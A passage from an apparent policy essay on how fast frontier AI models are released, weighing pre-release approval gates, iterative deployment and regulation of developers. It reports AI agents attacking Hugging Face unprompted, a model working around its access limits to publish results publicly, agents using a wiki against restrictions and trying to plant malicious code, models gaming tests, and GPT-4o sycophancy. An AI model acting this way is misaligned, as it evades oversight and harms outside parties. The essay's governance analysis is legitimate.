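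The claim about unassessed abilities predates the current pace of releases. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, and suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind, who also signed the July letter, makes the stronger claim that although we can test whether an AI behaves well, "we cannot yet test whether it will ..." If he is right, extra weeks with today's tests would help only a little, and the field mainly needs better tests.

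Amodei thinks risk is building up because AI now does much of the work of building the next AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also points to an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The attack did little damage, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer did not have its agents under control, but weaker evidence about release intervals, because the agents were in a safety test at the time and were not being used by customers.

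### What the letter and Amodei ask for

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They see a real risk that AI progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet or to make fewer releases.

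The letter's signers turn to government because they think competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a growing consensus among people who build AI in America. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

The signatures show that some people at the top of these companies share the worry, but not that most employees do. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count in which the signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names from the first day, almost half of them from Anthropic. The letter's mild wording also made it easier to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause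 human extinction, complained that the letter understates the danger. He argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

In September, Amodei went further and wrote that developers must slow how fast they improve their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He wants each company to take adequate time to make its models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that it has, but he does not want companies to stop training. His plan starts with evaluators embedded in each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace of progress, and the last step would be an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

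Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could not study those problems in them, as they can now. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use the time for: running AI companies more carefully, aligning models with human values, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them for longer. This is a good reply to people who think a delay only postpones the same problems, but it depends on companies spending the time this way.

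Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some critics suspect that its chief executive wants rules that suit his own company. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* connects this suspicion with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The suspicion is a reason to examine the details of any rule Anthropic proposes, but it has little bearing on whether two months is enough time to assess a model.

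### Slower development or a gate before release

People who accept the four steps can still want quite different policies. A gate before release blocks a model until it passes an assessment, so a developer whose models passed quickly could go on releasing them every two months. Slower development limits how fast capabilities improve, including in models used only internally, but a developer could still release often if each version improved less.

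Lifland mainly wants slower development. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at certain levels of capability. He still thinks the government should be able to block a model, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

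Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Under the legislation he outlines, government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test frontier models, and the government could block a release. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

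That waiting period is longer than OpenAI's median release interval, but it might not slow progress much. In Lifland's model, it delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if developers kept to it throughout.

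A gate on releases is much easier to enforce than a limit on the rate of self-improvement, because everyone can see when a developer releases a model. The New Indian Express argues that nobody can observe that rate from outside, since a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. It cites as a parallel the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Embedded evaluators might solve the problem inside a cooperative company, but they would not help with a country that refuses to let them in.

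### The comparison with drug approval

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 before either of his essays on pacing, compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers get them wrong. It proposes a system based mostly on aviation, in which an outside body would test every model above a certain amount of training computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. Anderljung and colleagues had already listed licences for frontier models as an option in 2023.

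The argument from drugs to AI rests on five premises, and they are not equally strong.

*The product can do serious harm that its users can't see in advance.* Just as patients can't tell from looking at a pill whether it will damage their hearts, users can't tell from a conversation whether a model would help someone make a weapon. This premise is least controversial for cyberattacks, where models have already broken into real systems.

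*Tests before sale can reveal enough of the harm.* Drug trials do this, since most drugs fail them. AI tests have a much weaker record. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, says that models increasingly cheat in tests and learn to recognise when someone is testing them. A drug can't respond to being tested. Dotiwalla's doubt is also a problem here, because the worse the tests are, the less a gate achieves. People who distrust the tests therefore have more reason to want slower development than to want a gate.

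The premise that a company shouldn't judge its own product applies well to AI, because AI developers, like drug companies, have a large financial stake in the result. Chan adds that outside evaluators depend on companies for access and so have to stay on good terms with them.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, disputes that the harm comes after release: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argues that a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests, as happened with Hugging Face. But drug regulation also has an earlier check, before the first human trial. Amodei's November proposal would require risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and would let the government block any of these steps.

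*The delay does less harm than it prevents.* Amodei thinks the seven or eight years a drug typically spends in the regulatory process will be too long once AI is designing better drugs. He wants AI to be approved before sale, but not on that timetable. Even the FDA's ten-month review would last about as long as five of OpenAI's recent release intervals.

### A general-purpose model has no stated use

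The main objection to drug-style approval is that nobody can say what a frontier model is supposed to do. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood sugar in adults with type 2 diabetes, so researchers can measure blood sugar in a trial and weigh the benefit against the side effects. People use a frontier model to write software, draft contracts and keep them company when they are lonely. A trial would have no single outcome to measure and no agreed benefit to weigh against the harm, and testers can check only the uses they have thought of.

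Supporters of a gate can reply that it does not need to measure benefit. Amodei's June proposal would assess four dangers and leave customers to decide whether the model is useful. The FAA similarly certifies that an airliner is safe to fly without considering the purpose of its flights. The use of drugs is also less closely tied to what regulators assessed than the objection suggests. Doctors in the United States can legally prescribe an approved drug for conditions that the FDA never considered, and they often do.

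I would expect this reply to work well for cyberattacks, less well for loss of control.

Evaluators can test whether a model is able to break into a practice network. They have no equivalent test for loss of control, because the worry is about how a model will act in situations they can't reproduce. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects contested judgement calls, given the state of the science. The narrower gate would also ignore harms outside the four categories, so it would not stop a model that gives more false answers than its predecessor, as Claude Opus 5 did on one test, or one that makes its users lonelier over a year.

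### What would show that the view is wrong

The claim about minimum time would fail if longer assessment rarely found anything important. To check this, outside evaluators could keep testing a model for six months after its release and record when they found each serious fault. If nearly all the faults appeared in the first two weeks, and the later ones would not have changed the decision to release, a two-month interval would leave enough time. Better automated tests could also make two months enough by shortening the minimum.

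The claim that models' abilities go unassessed would be wrong if tests of one version reliably predicted the dangerous abilities of the next. Evaluators could check this by publishing their predictions before each release and comparing them with the results.

If risk is building up, serious incidents should become more frequent or more severe relative to how much people use the models. A flat or falling rate over several years of releases every two months would be evidence against the view. A short period with few serious incidents would be much weaker evidence, because people who hold this view expect the worst harm to come from models more capable than today's.

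In September 2026, Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If the best agents still can't do anything close to this in realistic simulations by September 2027, he will have been wrong about how little time there is.

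## The view that frequent small releases are safer

OpenAI has long argued that a developer can't learn everything it needs to know about a model before release, because some faults appear only when people use the model. It favors iterative deployment, which means releasing models in small steps and using what it observes to make the next one safer. Supporters say that small steps make each change easier to understand, and they expect society to adapt gradually and fixes to reach users quickly.

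### From GPT-2 to the present

In 2019, OpenAI at first released only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2. It feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. In June 2020, it began offering the successor, GPT-3, through an online service that kept the model on OpenAI's own computers. It started with a small group of users and limited how much each could do.

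OpenAI expected people to use GPT-3 for disinformation campaigns, so it capped the length of the text the model could write. A pilot study then found that such caps made little difference to how often users broke the rules. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that the misuse OpenAI found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, neither of which had featured much in its risk assessments. This is decent evidence that developers learn things from real use that they don't learn from research, since OpenAI had studied misuse for years and still guessed wrong about which kinds would be common. However, OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and a careful disinformation campaign is harder to spot than spam.

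In 2023, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI generally smarter than humans. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one, and that releasing weaker systems first leaves fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* added that society needs time to adjust.

The argument depends on progress being continuous, as OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* acknowledged in 2025. If it is, the current model is the best available guide to the next. But if AI went suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, today's models would teach developers little about the world-changing ones, and it would make sense to treat even weak models with great caution. OpenAI now believes progress is continuous, and cites its handling of GPT-2 as an example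 of the more cautious approach.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and co-wrote its 2022 account, objects that OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 in steps. He also complains, according to Fortune (2025), that the new statement biases OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage and OpenAI agree that releases teach developers something but disagree about what a developer should do while the evidence is incomplete.

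OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the approach again in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and other organisations. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he called these incidents lessons and argued that contact with reality is the only way OpenAI knows to make the technology safe. But at the same event he also said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

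### One release a year or six

Suppose a developer improves its models by 15 ECI points a year, roughly the recent rate at the frontier. It can deliver the whole gain in one release, or split it into six releases of 2.5 points each, close to the average step today. On either schedule, it can use a staged rollout, giving the model to a small share of users and adding more only if monitoring finds no serious problem. It can also roll back, returning users to the previous version.

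Suppose that one change introduces a fault that users notice within three days. If the developer has 500 million users and starts with 1 per cent of them, the fault reaches 5 million people instead of 500 million. This protection is the same on both schedules, but the fault is easier to find and undo when releases are frequent. With one release a year, engineers have to search a year of changes for the cause, and users lose a year of improvement in a rollback. With six, engineers have two months of changes to search and users lose only 2.5 points, so the developer has less reason to resist a rollback.

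If the fault takes six months to appear, the yearly schedule works better. Users have been on one model the whole time, so the developer can trace the harm to that model and fix it before the next release. On the two-month schedule, three successors have come out by then, and they may all have the fault. If so, going back one version wouldn't remove it. People who have used several versions also can't easily tell which one harmed them.

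A dangerous ability might also emerge 8 points above the starting level. It would reach the public in month 8 with the fourth of six releases, or in month 12 with a single release. Frequent releases therefore expose the public sooner, but the third release, at 7.5 points, might have come close to doing the dangerous task, which would have been a warning. That warning is useful only if the ability grows smoothly and someone is testing for it.

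Both schedules deliver 15 points a year, so smaller steps give society earlier notice but no extra time. A school that needs two years to redesign its exams faces 30 points of change under either schedule. OpenAI's concern for gradual adaptation is therefore also a reason to slow the yearly gain. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI accepted that a slower transition would be easier to make safe, and suggested that the most advanced developers might eventually agree to limit how fast they increase computing power.

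Some supporters reply that waiting makes the later steps bigger. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a moratorium on large training runs would let unused computing power accumulate, making a sudden jump in capabilities more likely afterwards. This is a reasonable argument against pausing training, but it doesn't show that developers should release often. A developer that keeps training but releases only once a year doesn't build up unused computing power, although the gap widens between the models its staff use and the ones the public has seen.

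### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Tuesday, Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow,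 according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before launch, but none measured sycophancy. The company had also given the update to a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the trial users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI thinks the training had a similar weakness, because a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

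The case supports two of the claims for iterative deployment, since use revealed the fault within days and OpenAI fixed it almost as quickly. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behavioural problems block a release, so later models should benefit. But its own testers had noticed something before launch, so it didn't need hundreds of millions of users for a first warning. The case also counts against the claim that small changes are easy to understand. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, but the problem apparently came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

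In a later case, in 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff, but not the public, access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. During one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a way around the limits on its outside access, then published the results on a public website, as the benchmark's instructions for entrants specified. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from failures like this one, and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

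OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents this internal trial as a success for iterative deployment. Although OpenAI evaluated its own results, the trial is good evidence for starting with a few closely watched users. It doesn't support releasing a new model to the public every two months, because a developer that released once a year could run the same trial.

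### The precedent of continuous software delivery

Frequent small releases have worked well for online software. By 2009, engineers at the photo-sharing site Flickr were releasing changes more than ten times a day. In this practice, called continuous delivery, programmers make small changes, test each one automatically and release it to a few users first. If errors rise or pages slow down, they restore the old code, often within minutes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's longer account of the GPT-4o episode to a good report on a software outage.

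Continuous delivery is safe when faults show up quickly, engineers can undo a change, and a single failure does limited damage. It can go badly wrong, even in ordinary software, when one of these conditions isn't met. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

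### Faults that take months to notice

Sycophancy was easy to see because it was in the text of every conversation. Dependence on a model, or the gradual loss of a skill, may become visible only after months, and the person affected may never connect it with the model. OpenAI admitted, in a passage quoted by Willison, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Deliberate misuse is also slow to surface, because the people responsible try to hide it. OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026).

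Supporters can reply that keeping a model in the laboratory for longer wouldn't reveal slow harms either. OpenAI found that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. No study before release could have measured the effects of a habit that people hadn't yet formed. This is a strong argument against a longer wait before release, but it doesn't justify replacing the model two months later, because studying slow harms requires people to keep using something similar for long enough.

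### Releases that nobody can undo

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own computers. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, and the developer can't recall or correct those copies or see how people use them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Staged rollout doesn't help much, because one member of the first group can share the file with everyone else.

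OpenAI's reply is to do more before release. Its 2025 statement says that a developer considering open weights should examine how a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, including by further training. Supporters could add that a small step matters less here too, since a slightly better open model gives attackers little that the previous one didn't. Both replies are sensible, but the first relies on testing instead of learning from release, and the second holds only if a small step can't add a serious new danger.

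Rolling back a hosted model doesn't undo what it has already done, either. OpenAI quickly took down the result its long-running model had published, but other entrants had already seen it, and at least six later record submissions credited it. That did no harm, but a stolen password or a working method of attack would spread the same way.

### Small steps with large effects

A small gain in general ability can produce a much larger gain in a dangerous one, because many attacks need a long series of steps to succeed in a row. If a model completes each of ten independent steps 80 per cent of the time, it completes the whole attack with probability

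0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

If a new version raises the rate for each step to 90 per cent, the probability becomes

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The attack is now more than three times as likely to work, although the improvement on each step looks modest. A capability index could easily fail to show this increase because it averages over many tasks.

Supporters reply that developers should measure dangerous abilities directly and restrict access when a model reaches a set threshold. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes the model as a significant step up in cyber capabilities. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level, which requires stronger safeguards during development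 and before release. Fortune reports that OpenAI delayed the launch by some weeks and planned to watch how a small group used the model before giving more organisations access.

For the most dangerous abilities, OpenAI relies on tests and restrictions before release, much as supporters of a gate do. It has since moved further in that direction. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

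The remaining disagreement is about how much harm to accept along the way. In October, Altman told Politico that the world should tolerate some bad outcomes in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to decide how widely to use it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Thế giới nên chấp nhận những điều tồi tệ của AI*. He made an exception for catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control.

Critics doubt that a company will recognise when it should stop. OpenAI promised in 2023 to change its plans significantly if the risks of continuous deployment outweighed the benefits. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this to an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. OpenAI's delays and restrictions in 2026 show that the promise had some effect, but its two-week pause in training came only after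 its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Learning from incidents is safe only while the first incident of each kind is small enough to recover from.

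## The view that the individual model is the wrong thing to assess

People who want a gate and people who favour small releases both treat the launch of a new model as the most important moment. Two other arguments make the launch, and so the two-month release interval, less important. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI does most of its good and harm when people use it, so overseers should inspect the uses. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan think overseers should inspect the company.

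### Inspecting the uses

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Both changed society enormously, but over decades. Researchers first invent a method, and companies build products with it. People and firms then decide whether to use the products, and wider use often has to wait for organisations and laws to change. Release intervals measure only the early part of this process. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that "the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant" to AI's effects.

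They argue that the later stages are slowest where mistakes are costly. Across about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as who might commit a crime, they found that most organisations still used decades-old statistical methods. Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution makes sense. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so more testing on the same records would not have exposed the mistake.

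The evidence is weaker for everyday use. The Knight Institute essay cites a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and use has probably grown a lot since.

The overseer of a model's use would often be an agency that already regulates the activity, as the FDA regulates medical devices. For a model used in a hospital, the agency would look at the whole system, including the data the model receives and the staff who check its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour continuous monitoring and audits before or during use, but they don't set a schedule.

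A new version would then matter only when someone switched to it. A hospital would presumably have to test the new version in its own system, while a shop that uses the same model to write product descriptions could switch freely. The hospital could skip versions, but only while the developer keeps the old one running. A hospital that adopted Claude Opus 4 at launch could have moved straight to Opus 4.8, skipping four versions. But Anthropic withdrew Opus 4 less than four weeks after Opus 4.8 came out, so the hospital would have had little time to test it.

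Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to deliberate misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the user is advertising a product or trying to steal a password. They would therefore put most of the defences in email filters, browsers and the systems that attackers target.

### Inspecting the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would apply the law to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. They estimate that five to ten American firms make frontier systems, so a regulator could know each of them well.

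Supporters of this view prefer to assess the company, partly because a model is hard to define in law. Lawmakers have often judged a model's danger roughly by the computing power used to train it. But OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, and would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that year. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, criticises the European Union's AI Act for covering "models" when systems and agents built from them may be becoming important sources of risk. Developers can also retrain or combine existing models, which makes it unclear when the result counts as a new model.

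Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare AI developers with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the company does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A model that the developer hosts is more like the bank's product, because the developer can change it after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o for its existing users. An open-weight model is closer to the drug, so continuous oversight of the developer offers less protection once the weights are public.

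The inspector would look at how a company trains and tests its models, uses them internally, protects its secrets and guards against sabotage by staff. The mildest law would only require the company to disclose these things. A stricter one could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and constant inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan specify whom to regulate but don't choose between these options, so their proposal leaves open whether the government could block a release.

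Under this proposal, the developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it found, including in models still being trained. It would also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. A new version number would not by itself trigger any requirement, because the boundaries between models would have no legal significance.

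This doesn't completely avoid the problem of definition, because someone still has to decide which gains are substantial. A typical version improves so little that a developer could honestly describe six in a row as minor, even if they added up to a large gain over the year. Regular reports would at least show the total, which a rule that considered each release separately could miss.

Companies have begun to accept some continuous oversight. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #188* (2026), the accord AI companies signed at the White House in September calls on them to complete their plans for embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could watch a developer's work between releases as well as before them, but the accord is voluntary.

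### How aviation approves the maker

Aviation regulators have long inspected the maker's organisation as well as the aircraft. In the European Union, a company needs a design organisation approval to design an airliner and a production organisation approval to build one. The regulator checks that the designers are competent and that engineers who did not produce a design verify that it meets the rules. The approval has no expiry date, but inspectors normally review the organisation over a cycle of up to two years. The FAA similarly certifies makers' production and authorises some of their employees to do certification work on its behalf.

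When an approved European company changes an aircraft, it classifies the change as minor or major. It can approve minor changes itself, under procedures the regulator has accepted, but major ones normally need the regulator's approval. A new type of aircraft needs its own certificate, even if the company has a good record.

Aviation therefore supports only part of the case for inspecting developers. It shows that a regulator can let routine changes through without assessing each one, which would be very useful when new AI versions arrive every two months. But the aviation regulator can do this because it has already approved the design the company is changing and has detailed rules for deciding which changes are major. A close AI equivalent would fully assess each generation, roughly once a year, and rely on inspecting the developer for the smaller versions in between.

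### A new version can reach everyone at once

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* calls ChatGPT a clear example of fast adoption, because it reportedly reached 100 million users within two months. This seems to contradict the claim that adoption is slow, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that having access to a capability is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. They also cite a survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

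This is a good reply for professional work but a poor one for ordinary users of an existing service. Narayanan and Kapoor note in the same guide that GPT-5 greatly increased the use of reasoning models, because ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. OpenAI could change what people used without waiting for them to decide. If an update like the sycophantic one to GPT-4o seriously harmed one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, it would harm 5,000 people, most of them outside any hospital or bank that a regulator was watching. Inspecting the developer works better here, because an inspector can check whether the company tries updates on a small group first and what it measures.

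Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations. They argue that the danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. Programs that anyone can download have outperformed people at finding security flaws in software for years, yet they became important tools for defence. They would spend more on protecting hospitals and power grids, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. They doubt the value of strict controls on releases because openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. However, they accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare.

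Hospitals that are slow to adopt AI are often slow to repair their software too. If new versions keep giving attackers new methods, defenders have only until the next release to prepare, and slow adoption makes their position worse.

### Harm can happen inside the developer

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe other cases in which OpenAI agents under evaluation used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. They present their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

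One way to rescue the original claim is to count any test with a route to the internet as a use. The same defences would then apply, such as isolating the agents and giving them only the access they need. But an agency that regulates hospitals or banks would still have no reason to inspect OpenAI's test environment. Ball and Ramakrishnan have a much better answer, because their regular reports would cover models in training and internal use. Developers can also adjust internal models continuously, without a release that would prompt outsiders to look.

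Recursive self-improvement could undermine the argument about uses more broadly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it to remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, but they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. Anyone who agrees with Amodei that recursive self-improvement has already begun has a strong reason to watch what developers do before release.

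### A good company can still make a dangerous product

Boeing was an approved maker when two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and FAA-authorised Boeing employees had done much of the certification work. It was still approved in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to secure it were missing. Supporters of organisational oversight can fairly reply that the inspectors were too lenient and that a sound company would have caught these faults, but this means that the reliability of an approval depends on the quality of the inspection.

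The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is a harder case. De Havilland tested its cabin at well above normal operating pressure, but two Comets broke up in flight in 1954 after repeated pressurisation cracked the metal. The company's fatigue test had overestimated how long the cabin would last because engineers used a section they had already exposed to very high pressure, which made the metal more resistant to fatigue. An inspector who looked only at procedures would have found a careful company running a demanding test.

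AI developers could make the same kind of mistake if models behave well only when they recognise a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan could correctly answer that approving each model would rely on the same bad tests, although requiring approval before release might give outside evaluators time to try different tests. They also don't want oversight of companies to be the only form of regulation. Ramakrishnan (2026) has since called for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to ensure that developers properly investigate and reduce risks in advance, which could easily include a check before release.

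A spending threshold would also miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could stop a large developer from splitting itself up to avoid the law, as they already do in banking. They admit they don't have a very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller firms.

### Facts that would separate the views

Investigators could rerun each serious incident with the developer's previous model in the same set-up. If the older model usually did similar damage, better controls would have helped more than holding back the new one. If only the new model did it, that would support assessing each model individually. Supporters of small releases would also need to show that the new fault appeared among the first few users, before it could spread.

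Regulators could also measure how soon hospitals, banks and power companies use new versions for decisions where mistakes could do serious harm. If these organizations usually take a year or more, those who oversee how AI is used have time to work even when developers release new models every two months. If automatic updates switch the organizations to new versions within weeks, those overseers have as little time as everyone else. The Knight Institute essay names the adoption rate of new applications as a key measure.

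The case for inspecting companies depends on evidence that a company's practices predict the safety of what it releases. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause these results, but a handful of companies is too few to establish that. For AI, outside evaluators could rate each developer's practices at the start of a year and then count the serious faults in its models. If well-run developers had as many faults as badly run ones, inspecting the company would be a poor substitute for assessing the model.

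## How much testing a model gets before release

Developers seldom publish how many days outside testers had with a model. Much of the public record comes from testers who complained, so it probably overrepresents the worst cases. It still shows that some testers now get far less time than they had with GPT-4, and that more time would not solve several of their other problems.

### The documented windows

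In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to days for newer models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. City AM says this sometimes meant less than a week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) attributes the claims to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models. All three outlets were repeating the same Financial Times article, so their agreement confirms only what the newspaper printed. The comparison may also be uneven, because it seems to compare the whole testing period for GPT-4 with the time individual testers had with o3, one of the newer models.

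Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automated tests had saved time. A former employee had complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, instead of the version it later released. OpenAI said the two were nearly identical. It also stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. This largely answers the complaint about versions but doesn't address the complaint about testing time.

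Testers made similar complaints to Axios in July 2026. Some had days to study a model instead of the weeks they used to have. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on requests stopped them from finishing large tests before the release. The length of access can therefore overstate how much testing was done.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the best-documented recent case of testing before release. METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR does not say how many days it had for testing, but it published its findings on 26 June, 13 days before the general release. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also tested the model early, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

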